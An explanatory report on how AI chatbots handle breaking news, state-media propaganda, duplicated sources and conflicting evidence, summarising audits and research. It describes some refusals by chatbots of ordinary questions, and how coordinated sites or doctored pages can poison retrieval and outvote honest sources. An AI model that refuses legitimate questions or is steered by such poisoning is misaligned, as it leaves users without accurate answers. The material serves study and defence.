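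The figures in the last column can't establish whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because NewsGuard's standard set of questions includes some from a user trying to produce propaganda, and the July 2026 figures leave those out. The two 24% figures also measure different things. The July figure is the share of false answers, while the August figure would also include refusals. Chinese chatbots score so badly in the August audit mainly because they often decline to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which is a serious fault but a different one from telling users something false.

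All these audits also start from claims that the testers already know to be false, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would do very well on them. That chatbot would also have wrongly denied that Maduro had been captured.

### How often assistants cite state media

Some researchers count the sources that chatbots cite, whether or not the answer is true. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% for demands for material to support a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

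Other counts are higher. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found state-controlled sources in 35% of answers to foreign-policy questions, and in 51% of ChatGPT's, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum graded the answers with its own AI model. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that most answers about international conflicts cited propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries". That category is broader than state media and easier to apply too widely, because an outlet can be aligned with a government that doesn't own it.

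State media is sometimes the right source to cite. If the user asks what the Russian government says about a strike, for example, its news agency is the right place to look. NPR found that most AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Citing Russian state media can also raise a legal difficulty in the European Union, which has sanctioned several Russian outlets. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that chatbots were still citing one of them in July 2026.

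### The language of the question

The same question can lead to a data void in one language and plenty of good reporting in another. In NewsGuard's July 2026 audit, someone asked Mistral's chatbot in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. It replied that there was no credible evidence of such a petition. Asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

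Together, the 11 chatbots gave false answers 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English, though ChatGPT, Gemini and Pi did slightly better in Mandarin. Stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

The subject mattered more than the language. Claims about Taiwan drew false answers 38% of the time in Mandarin and 33% in English, compared with 25% and 15% for claims about the West. NewsGuard attributes this to how few foreign outlets cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to supply much of what a search finds. Switching to English doesn't help much if nobody has reported the story in English.

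The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that language had almost no effect. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 each for French and German. But all five languages it tested, including English, have large independent presses, and the chatbots often fetched the same English pages whichever language the user wrote in. Sadeghi describes tests by other groups in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where those articles compete with fewer reliable sources.

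The language of a question can affect the answer even without a search, because the model learned each language from different texts. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. According to Lin and Blachez, almost a quarter of the material about these leaders and institutions in one widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with phrasing that the Chinese state had coordinated. NPR reports that the researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. So a government can shape what models learn if it controls most of what people publish in a language, which is much more control than the Pravda network has in English.

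Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which draws on 118 million state media articles, estimates that these articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. It also finds that models' answers differ more across languages when the models retrieve state media aimed at foreign audiences.

The language of a question can change the death toll a model reports. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel asked an older OpenAI model how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They used Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets. The model gave lower figures in the attacker's language. It had no search tool, so the difference came from training. People on opposite sides of a war could therefore ask about the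 same airstrike and get different figures, each suiting their own side's account.

An assistant with search can find more reports because it isn't limited to the user's language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that when only a Turkish page had debunked certain conspiracy theories, chatbots found the page and relayed its information in English. For a disputed strike, an assistant should search at least in the languages of both sides and in a language with many news outlets outside the conflict. If it searched in only one language, it should say so.

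### When nothing reliable turns up

Sometimes an assistant searches well and still finds no source it can rely on, so it has to decide whether to abstain. In an older test described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search was the only tool that never abstained. It answered all 200 queries, and 57% of its answers were completely wrong.

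A bare refusal can also leave the user worse off. They will probably turn to a search engine, and when good sources are missing, searching can increase people's belief in misinformation, as a researcher explains in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*. The user also can't tell why the assistant refused. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysts put slanted questions about Ukraine to Gemini, it replied that it couldn't help with "topics that may be inappropriate or unsafe". The institute praised this as a safeguard, but to an ordinary user it would look much like a Chinese chatbot declining to discuss Taiwan.

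A vague answer is hardly better than one that repeats a false claim. In the study of 63 fabrications, the models repeated only 3% of them, but another 16% of the answers left the reader unable to tell whether the claim was true.

An assistant that finds no reliable reports should describe its search and the result. For the Tarvask explosion, it might write: "As of 3.20 p.m. I have found no report from anyone who has reached the depot, and no official statement on the cause. Some anonymous posts blame a drone, but I can't trace them to a witness. The civil defence office is likely to publish first." This answer doesn't name a cause, because the evidence doesn't support one, but it still tells the user that the drone claim has no known source and where to look next.

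If the assistant has found a claim only in state media, it should say so. Suppose a user had asked about Jepp Hansen on the day the story appeared. A better response than repeating that a Danish instructor had died, or refusing to answer, would be: "I found this claim only in Russian state media and on sites that copy them. Denmark has not confirmed it, and I found no independent report." This tells the user what Russia is claiming and why there isn't yet good reason to believe it. ChatGPT did something similar in the NPR test when the researchers asked about the Taiwanese petition. It said the figures seemed to come from Chinese state outlets and accounts linked to them, not from an audited count of signatures.

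The wording has to make the source's interest plain. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers in which a Pravda link did not support a falsehood. About a third of these presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports", which treats a propaganda site like a newspaper that disagrees with other accounts.

A claim reported only by state media may still be true. Governments are often the first to report an earthquake in their own country, and they are often right. As with a model's missing record of a recent event, a lack of other reports is evidence against a claim only if someone else could have known. The Danish government would know if one of its instructors had died, so a lack of confirmation from Danish officials is fairly strong evidence against the story. The lack of independent reports from Tarvask means very little, because the army keeps reporters out.

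The assistant also has to recognise state media, which aren't always labelled. ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Copilot supported the petition story by citing AmigoNews, an English-language site that the French government's disinformation agency has traced to employees of Chinese state media. Since the assistant can't be sure of recognising every such site, it should say "I found no independent confirmation" and avoid promising that the remaining sources are independent.

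Maristany de las Casas recommends that developers either block Russian state sources or label them clearly. Blocking makes sense for a network like Pravda, which only copies other sources, because the originals remain available, but it works badly for a government's own statements. In Tarvask, only the government and the rebels have been near the depot, so an assistant that blocked both would have no account of the explosion.

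## Weighing one source against another

An assistant that has both the government's and the rebels' accounts of the Tarvask explosion must decide how much to believe each. Probability theory is a better guide than the number of pages on each side, since fifty pages may contain only one statement.

### How much one report is worth

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of the report if the claim is false.

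Suppose a local reporter says a drone hit the depot. She reports such strikes 80% of the time when they happen and 20% of the time when they don't, so her report is four times as likely if the strike happened as if it didn't. This turns even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If two more reporters with the same record investigate separately and agree with her, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. But if the other two only reprint her story, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because they would have reprinted it whether or not she was right.

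Sources are often only partly dependent on each other. Three reporters might each visit the depot but rely on the same army interpreter. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source when each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they count as three independent reports. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as only 1.7, so even mild dependence removes about two-thirds of what the extra reports would have added. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.3.

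To find out whether reports are independent, an assistant has to trace each one to the original source of its support, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls its "evidence root". Two articles based on one press release share a root, while two sets of first-hand interviews have separate ones. The evidence also has to bear on the exact claim, so a photographer's confirmation that the depot burned does not confirm that a drone hit it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about medical studies.

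The same arithmetic shows that an official denial can be very weak evidence. Suppose the government would blame a gas leak 99% of the time if there had been one, and 95% of the time if a drone had got through, because a successful strike would embarrass the army. Its statement then multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a 50% chance to 51%. An admission that a drone hit the depot would be much stronger evidence. If the government would say this 5% of the time after a strike and 0.1% of the time after a leak, the admission multiplies the odds of a strike by 50, which raises a 50% chance to 98%.

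For three days in January 2020, Iran blamed a technical fault for the crash of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. It then admitted that its own forces had shot the plane down by mistake. The admission nearly settled the question of what happened, though the earlier denials had been almost useless as evidence.

An admission is this strong as evidence only if it goes against the speaker's interests. A government that wants a reason to bomb rebel bases might be glad to announce a drone strike, and then the ratio falls back towards 1. The rebels' claim of responsibility is similarly weak evidence if they claim every fire within reach.

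### Estimating reliability from the claims

Nobody publishes figures like 80% and 20% for real sources. Truth-discovery algorithms try to estimate them from the claims themselves. According to Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, most work on one principle: a source is reliable if it often gives true answers, and an answer is probably true if reliable sources give it. Since neither is known at the start, the algorithm goes round in a loop:

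1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and pick the answer with the highest total.
3. Raise the weight of sources that gave the picked answers and lower the weight of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Copying between sources can make this weighing unreliable. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3 and add some mistakes of their own.

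| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
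| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. TruthFinder, an earlier algorithm that weights sources by accuracy, does no better, because it accepts everything source 3 lists. It reduces all confidence scores by a fixed factor to allow for copying, but it doesn't detect which sources copied from which.

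Dong and colleagues detect copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes, which independent sources rarely make. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from another source. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, while a copier and the source it copies do so about 16% of the time. By their formula, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate sources often agree without copying.

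The algorithm then counts each probable copier as a fraction of a vote. In the example, it first puts the chance of copying at 99% among sources 3, 4 and 5, and at 87% between sources 1 and 2, which agree on three researchers. After the discounts, Google leads Washington for Halevy by 1.30 votes to 1.24. With most answers now corrected, every answer that sources 1 and 2 share counts as true, and the chance that one copied the other falls to 18%. A version that also estimates accuracy starts every source at 80%. After eleven rounds, it rates source 1 at 97% and source 3 at 40%, and its answers for all five researchers are correct.

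### How a coordinated majority wins

The loop starts with equal weights, so the majority has the advantage in the first round. If eight coordinated sites and two honest ones answer the same questions about a war, the eight win every vote, and the algorithm scores them as accurate and the honest pair as inaccurate. In the next round the eight carry more weight, and the algorithm treats their shared falsehoods as shared truths, which are weak evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying from the first round, before any group can dominate the voting.

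Coordinated sites can get around that check too. With the same assumed figures, each disagreement between two sites divides the odds of copying by five, so one staged disagreement about something trivial would offset the evidence of copying from almost nine shared correct answers. A network could also republish accurate news for months to build a good score and then insert one lie.

Breaking news poses a more basic obstacle to truth discovery, which needs many answers from each source. Dong and colleagues designed their method for facts that rarely change, such as who wrote a book. On the morning of the Tarvask explosion, there is only one question, and some of the people posting have no record of earlier answers.

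Comparing the wording of articles is more practical. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share must be higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles and the detector misses rewritten text. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded.

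A different test did much better on the reworded articles. It measures the share of names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article that are missing from the earlier one, since independent reporting usually adds some. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as another outlet, because journalists usually add details. An assistant will most easily mistake these articles for confirmation. When sources agree on a lie and write it up separately, there is no copying to detect, and Metales and colleagues call that problem unsolved.

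An alternative is to examine the reasons given in the passages. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the passages behind a claim offer varied support and fit the surrounding facts, without using information about who published them. Under the strongest coordinated attack, the system cut the error rate from 31.2% to 16.0%. But if every page the search returns contains the same false account, the system has nothing to compare it with.

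### Grading the source and the item separately

Intelligence services have long had to judge reports from people they can't fully trust. Many use the Admiralty code, named after British naval intelligence and later adopted by NATO. For each report, an analyst rates the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Item |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
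| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number. If a good news agency publishes a claim that satellite pictures contradict, the report might be B5. If a habitual liar says something that several independent witnesses confirm, it is E1. A single score would make these cases hard to tell apart and would hide either the agency's good record or the fact that the liar's statement was correct.

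The code also has separate grades for sources with a bad record and sources with no record. An unknown resident posting from Tarvask gets an F, while a ministry with a history of invented figures gets an E. An assistant should look for more information from the resident, but for a different source to replace the ministry. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, and fifty reprints of the same report don't provide that.

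One weakness is that the letter reflects a source's general record but not its stake in the present claim. A ministry may deserve a B on rainfall and an E on its own air strikes. Analysts can also slip into basing the number on the letter, so that they rate everything from an A source "probably true".

### What persuades a language model

Models don't apply any of these methods unless a developer builds them in. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is an early study of what sways them. The researchers gave models contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one real web paragraph for yes and one for no, and counted how often models adopted each paragraph's answer. Paragraphs that closely matched the question usually did best. Adding a line saying the text was about the question made models adopt a paragraph's answer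 more often, while adding scientific references had no effect or made them adopt it less often.

That study included models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old. The researchers also left out web addresses and dates, so the models weren't shown whether a paragraph came from a regulator or a blog. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested what happens when models are shown the source. It used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

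The researchers took 373 fictional people, places, companies and other things and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting tables. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't answer from their training. The researchers showed each model a pair without sources and then with an invented source above each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. The model had to choose between the two answers.

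The measure of preference was simple:

preference for a source = probability of its answer with both sources named − probability of the same answer with no sources named

If naming the sources raised an answer from 50% to 62%, the preference was 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models also favour answers based on their position.

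All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one. Their combined rankings put governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both people and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' choices in 38 of 195 comparisons, so asking an assistant which sources it trusts is not a reliable way to learn which ones it favours.

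Repetition overturned the ranking of sources. The researchers compared one government table with social media posts that agreed with each other, presented in three ways.

| How the posts appeared | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
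| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

When the table appeared only once, agreement between two accounts made little difference. Showing one account's table twice had almost as much effect as having two accounts post it separately. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, which makes them especially vulnerable to a network that mass-produces copies. People similarly rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

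The right answer to most of these puzzles was that nobody could tell. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%, which fell to 46% when the researchers named the sources.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to correct this. They kept an untouched copy as a teacher and showed it each conflict without repetition. They showed the student the same conflict with one table repeated, and adjusted it until its answers matched the teacher's. They also trained the student to match the teacher's answers when nothing was repeated.

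Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked on kinds of source that weren't in the training examples. Whether the trained model still gives proper weight to an independent second witness remains untested. A model that ignored all agreement would treat the three reporters at 64 to 1 as one.

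### Do newer models count better?

Schuster and colleagues tested no commercial assistants and did not let the models reason before answering. Metales and colleagues included two Gemini models in a test of 80 false claims about invented people. The figures show how many of the claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints, labelled as one source |
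|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently responded to the label, but it overcorrected. Three copies of one report should count as one, so it should have returned to about 64%. Instead, it rejected everything, including true claims with the same label. The Gemini models usually accepted a claim on the basis of a single unsupported report, and detecting copies can't fix that.

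Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 80 false claims when three outlets worded each one differently. Different wording is a reasonable sign that human journalists reported separately, but a language model can now reword a claim in seconds.

Removing copies before the model reads them is safer than asking it to discount them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues gave four models only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

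The strongest current models can do the arithmetic when someone supplies the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol figures for how reliable each report was and how far reports from one source shared their errors. Without further instructions, both models gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the errors were unrelated. The researchers then instructed them to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting. Both followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points because they discarded reports that contained real information. The same instruction helped the weaker GPT-6 Luna. An assistant reading news pages isn't given figures for how far their errors overlap, and finding this out is the hard part.

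### Models and their home countries

A model might also favour sources from its developer's home country, though the evidence for this is thin. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and an OpenAI model to rate world leaders from 1 to 5. China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, and higher in simplified Chinese than in English, but it still rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above him. France's Mistral did not particularly favour Macron.

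The researchers also instructed DeepSeek and the OpenAI model to hold a given opinion of a leader and then showed them false statements. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. This suggests how a bias could affect a model's judgment of facts. But the researchers didn't test which side a model would believe when accounts conflict, as they might if the Chinese and Philippine coastguards each described a collision.

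### When the government is a party

Ranking governments first makes sense for the questions Schuster and colleagues asked. Their invented agencies included civil registries, which would hold the records and have no reason to lie about a birthday. A defence ministry describing its own air strike also holds the records, but it has a strong reason to misreport them. If a model applies the same ranking to a war, it will favour the gas leak account of Tarvask before it has looked at any evidence. When two governments are fighting, the ranking favours neither, and a preference for popular sources then helps whichever side has the larger audience.

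Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking suits every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. An individual expert or eyewitness, such as a nurse who was in the ward, can rank above an institution.

Ranking governments last would be just as crude, because after an earthquake a health ministry may be the only body with access to every morgue. Even in a war, a government's statement can be strong evidence for one part of a claim and weak evidence for another. If an army says its shell killed 12 civilians, the admission makes it very likely that at least 12 died, but it is little help in judging whether the real figure is 40.

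An assistant should ask which sources could have known what happened, and what each would have said if the opposite were true. In Tarvask, both parties had access, and each would probably have given the same account whatever had happened, so their statements barely change the odds. The assistant is then correct to conclude that it can't tell which account is right, and it doesn't have to apologise for that.

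### Should assistants use fixed ratings?

A developer could build reliability ratings of news sites, such as NewsGuard's, into an assistant. The best argument for doing so is that the majority of sources can be wrong, and a network can't raise its rating by publishing a million pages. Li and colleagues explain that truth discovery works better on difficult material if the starting weights come from a trusted outside source or a small set of known facts. Critics can also inspect and dispute a published list, which they can't do with a ranking a model learned in training.

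One argument against relying on ratings is that they apply to outlets, but the claim often comes from someone else. When a highly rated agency writes that the governor's office counted twelve dead, the rating is a reason to believe that the office gave that number, but not that the number is right. Reliability also varies by subject, and Li and colleagues describe methods that give one website several scores for that reason. Ratings are slow to reflect a change of owner or a new censorship law. They also leave out the people who matter most in the first hours, such as a resident with a view of the depot. Finally, the people who compile ratings have their own opinions and customers, which may influence the scores.

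Signs of quality are also easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms that the source sent it. Metales and colleagues found no such benefit from the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, and two of their four models accepted identical text less often when it appeared under all three names.

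The objections justify limiting how an assistant uses ratings, but leaving ratings out would not make it neutral. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested already ranked sources, and no one had published or approved the ranking. A rating is most useful as a starting weight for an outlet's own reporting, scored separately for each subject. An assistant should never treat it as a measure of the credibility of the person the outlet quotes.

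## Recognising what kind of disagreement the sources contain

If two accounts still conflict after an assistant has weighed its sources, how it should present them depends on why they differ. A newer death toll replaces an older one, but if a health ministry and a relief agency counted in different ways, the assistant should give both totals. An assistant that confuses these cases will either present an outdated figure as part of a dispute or leave out a real disagreement.

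### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues at Google sorted disagreements between web pages into five types and set out how an assistant should respond to each type. The examples come from CONFLICTS, the set of test questions they published in June 2025.

| Type | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages date the Titanic's departure to "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
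| Complementary information | The biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Some pages recommend fasting for people with diabetes and others warn against it | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure and, if useful, mention the older ones |
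| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of the TV series *Prison Break* | Ignore the wrong page |

"Misinformation" here includes honest mistakes. The wrong *Prison Break* date was the day the season ended, so someone had probably mixed up two dates.

The annotators distinguished complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. The result can depend on the user's question. One person can accept that the ministry and the relief agency each counted what they say they counted, but if the user asks how many people died, the two totals conflict.

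### The CONFLICTS experiment

The researchers took 458 questions from five existing collections, which they chose because the answers to such questions often change over time, vary by place or divide opinion. Each question came with about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question separately and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5.

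The researchers then tested Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini with four kinds of prompt:

- an ordinary prompt, with only the question and the pages
- a two-step prompt, in which the model named the type of conflict and then answered with that label in view
- a one-step prompt, which listed the types and asked for the label and the answer together
- a prompt that supplied the annotators' label

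Gemini 2.5 Flash graded whether each answer behaved as expected, and matched human graders on 89 of 100 answers.

With the ordinary prompt, the models behaved as expected in 59% to 68% of cases. Giving them the correct label for the type of conflict raised this by about 24 points on average, compared with 9 points for the two-step prompt and 5.5 for the one-step prompt. The models rarely lacked the facts, since with the ordinary prompt they answered questions that had a single right answer correctly at least 87% of the time. But they identified the type of conflict correctly only 53% to 65% of the time, and always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

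The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, behaved as expected at these rates:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Named the type first | Given the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

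Naming the type of conflict first doubled the score on conflicting opinions but slightly lowered it where there was no conflict, probably because a model checking for a dispute sometimes reports one that isn't there.

When the researchers read 40 of this model's failures, they found two opposite kinds of error. On disputed questions, the model gave only one view, or gave several but leaned strongly towards one. On questions where the sources didn't conflict or some pages were outdated, it often hedged needlessly. For example, one answer about how many people had visited the International Space Station gave 258 as of May 2022, then added that other sources said over 260, as if the two figures conflicted. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and dated the older figures. A general instruction to be more cautious would reduce the one-sided answers but increase the needless hedging, so the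 model has to recognise whether the sources actually disagree.

### A second look at the numbers

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, reran much of the experiment on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type of disagreement 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning lowered the newer model's score to 66.7%.

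Their grades were much higher than the original ones. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as expected 87.9% of the time, where Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.7%. On conflicting opinions it scored 82.4%, compared with 36.2% for the reasoning version in 2025. Much of the gap seems to come from the grader, which was the same model working from fewer examples. It agreed with human reviewers on 92% of a sample, but the reviewers approved about 90% of those answers, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them almost as often.

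The correct label still raised scores, by 7.4 points with this grader and 5.7 with a second one. A label predicted by the model raised scores by 3.7 points with the first grader and not at all with the second. It is fairly safe to say that models answer better when they are told the type of conflict, but the 24-point gain may not replicate, and it's unclear how much a model gains from its own predictions.

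Khatri and colleagues also found that removing all publication dates barely affected how well models recognised outdated information. The models seem to rely on wording such as "former" or "as of". That is a weakness when a death toll is still being updated, because a noon report that says only "40 dead" contains no such wording.

Because examples of misinformation were scarce, the researchers took 96 questions whose sources did not conflict and rewrote one page for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of these cases and reported no conflict in 28%.

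### What the five types leave out

CONFLICTS provides little evidence about wars in progress. It contains only five natural cases of misinformation, too few to measure how well a model handles it. Cattan and colleagues think false pages are rare because search engines rank them low, but that protection is weakest in a data void. They also left out unsafe questions and assigned each question only one type of disagreement. A search about a war can return an outdated toll, a partisan account and a fabricated story together, so an assistant has to classify each disagreement separately.

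The type of disagreement may also be in dispute. The explosion in Tarvask had a real cause, so the gas leak and drone strike accounts are competing factual claims rather than opinions, and at least one is probably false. But an assistant can't follow the misinformation rule and ignore the false page until it knows which page is false, and each party would call the other's account misinformation. CONFLICTS lacks the type this case requires, one for factual disputes that the available evidence can't settle.

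### Later systems

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that each combine several problems. For example, a model asked when Michael Jordan was born might get a page about the basketball player (1963), one about a professor of the same name (1956) and a doctored page that says 1998. The model had to give every right answer and no false one. The best of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, did this for only 32.6% of the questions when it read all the pages together.

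The researchers then tried a debate method, giving each page to a separate copy of the model so that a well-documented answer couldn't displace a rarer one. Another copy summarised the answers, and the first copies could revise theirs over up to three rounds. This raised Llama's score only to 34.4%, though Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 20.6% to 26.4%. In a test with two valid answers, the ordinary method increasingly dropped one of them as more pages supported the other. Adding up to three doctored pages cut the ordinary method's score by 46%, and the debate method also lost accuracy but still scored higher.

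*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares pages two at a time. A small classifier handles most pairs and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The system then uses the newest page if the facts have changed, presents all sides of a difference of opinion, and picks the most credible source if two pages contradict each other on a fact. It scored 88.7% for detecting conflicts, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and identified the type of conflict correctly 74.3% of the time. Its answers were 5.3 to 6.1 points more accurate than those of the best competing system on three datasets. Part of that lead may exist because the grader gave higher marks for the system's layout, since removing its annotations lowered the score by more than 2 points. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points without the step that identifies the type of conflict.

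ConflictRAG had the most difficulty with differences of opinion, but its rule for factual contradictions is the greater risk in a war. The rule scores sources on five qualities and gives authority the most weight. Like the models that ranked governments first, it would probably favour the government's account of Tarvask.

A page can also contradict what the model learned in training, as reports of Maduro's capture did. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives two texts separate scores for whether they are about the same thing and whether they state the same facts. Texts that match on the subject but not on the facts are probably in conflict. The system gives the model both scores and an estimate of whether the model could answer from memory. Conflict detection rose from 71.2% to 84.3%, on the same kind of measure as ConflictRAG's. Ye and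 colleagues also say that misleading pages overrode the model's correct knowledge less often, but their results table shows the opposite, so that claim is doubtful.

In one study, models replaced a remembered answer with the one on the page about 42% of the time when they were least able to answer from memory, and 4% of the time when they were most able. Keeping a well-remembered answer is sensible when the question is about a capital city, but dangerous when it is about a president who may have just lost power.

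Models can also learn to recognise when the pages don't settle a question. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open-weight models to write a verdict on each page, name the type of conflict, and only then answer or refuse. They tested the models on 736 questions, including 128 that the pages couldn't answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and needless refusals, the models scored at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) reports that its namesake system, which adds up the evidence behind each answer, declined 68% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 8% for ordinary retrieval. About a quarter of the system's refusals were unnecessary.

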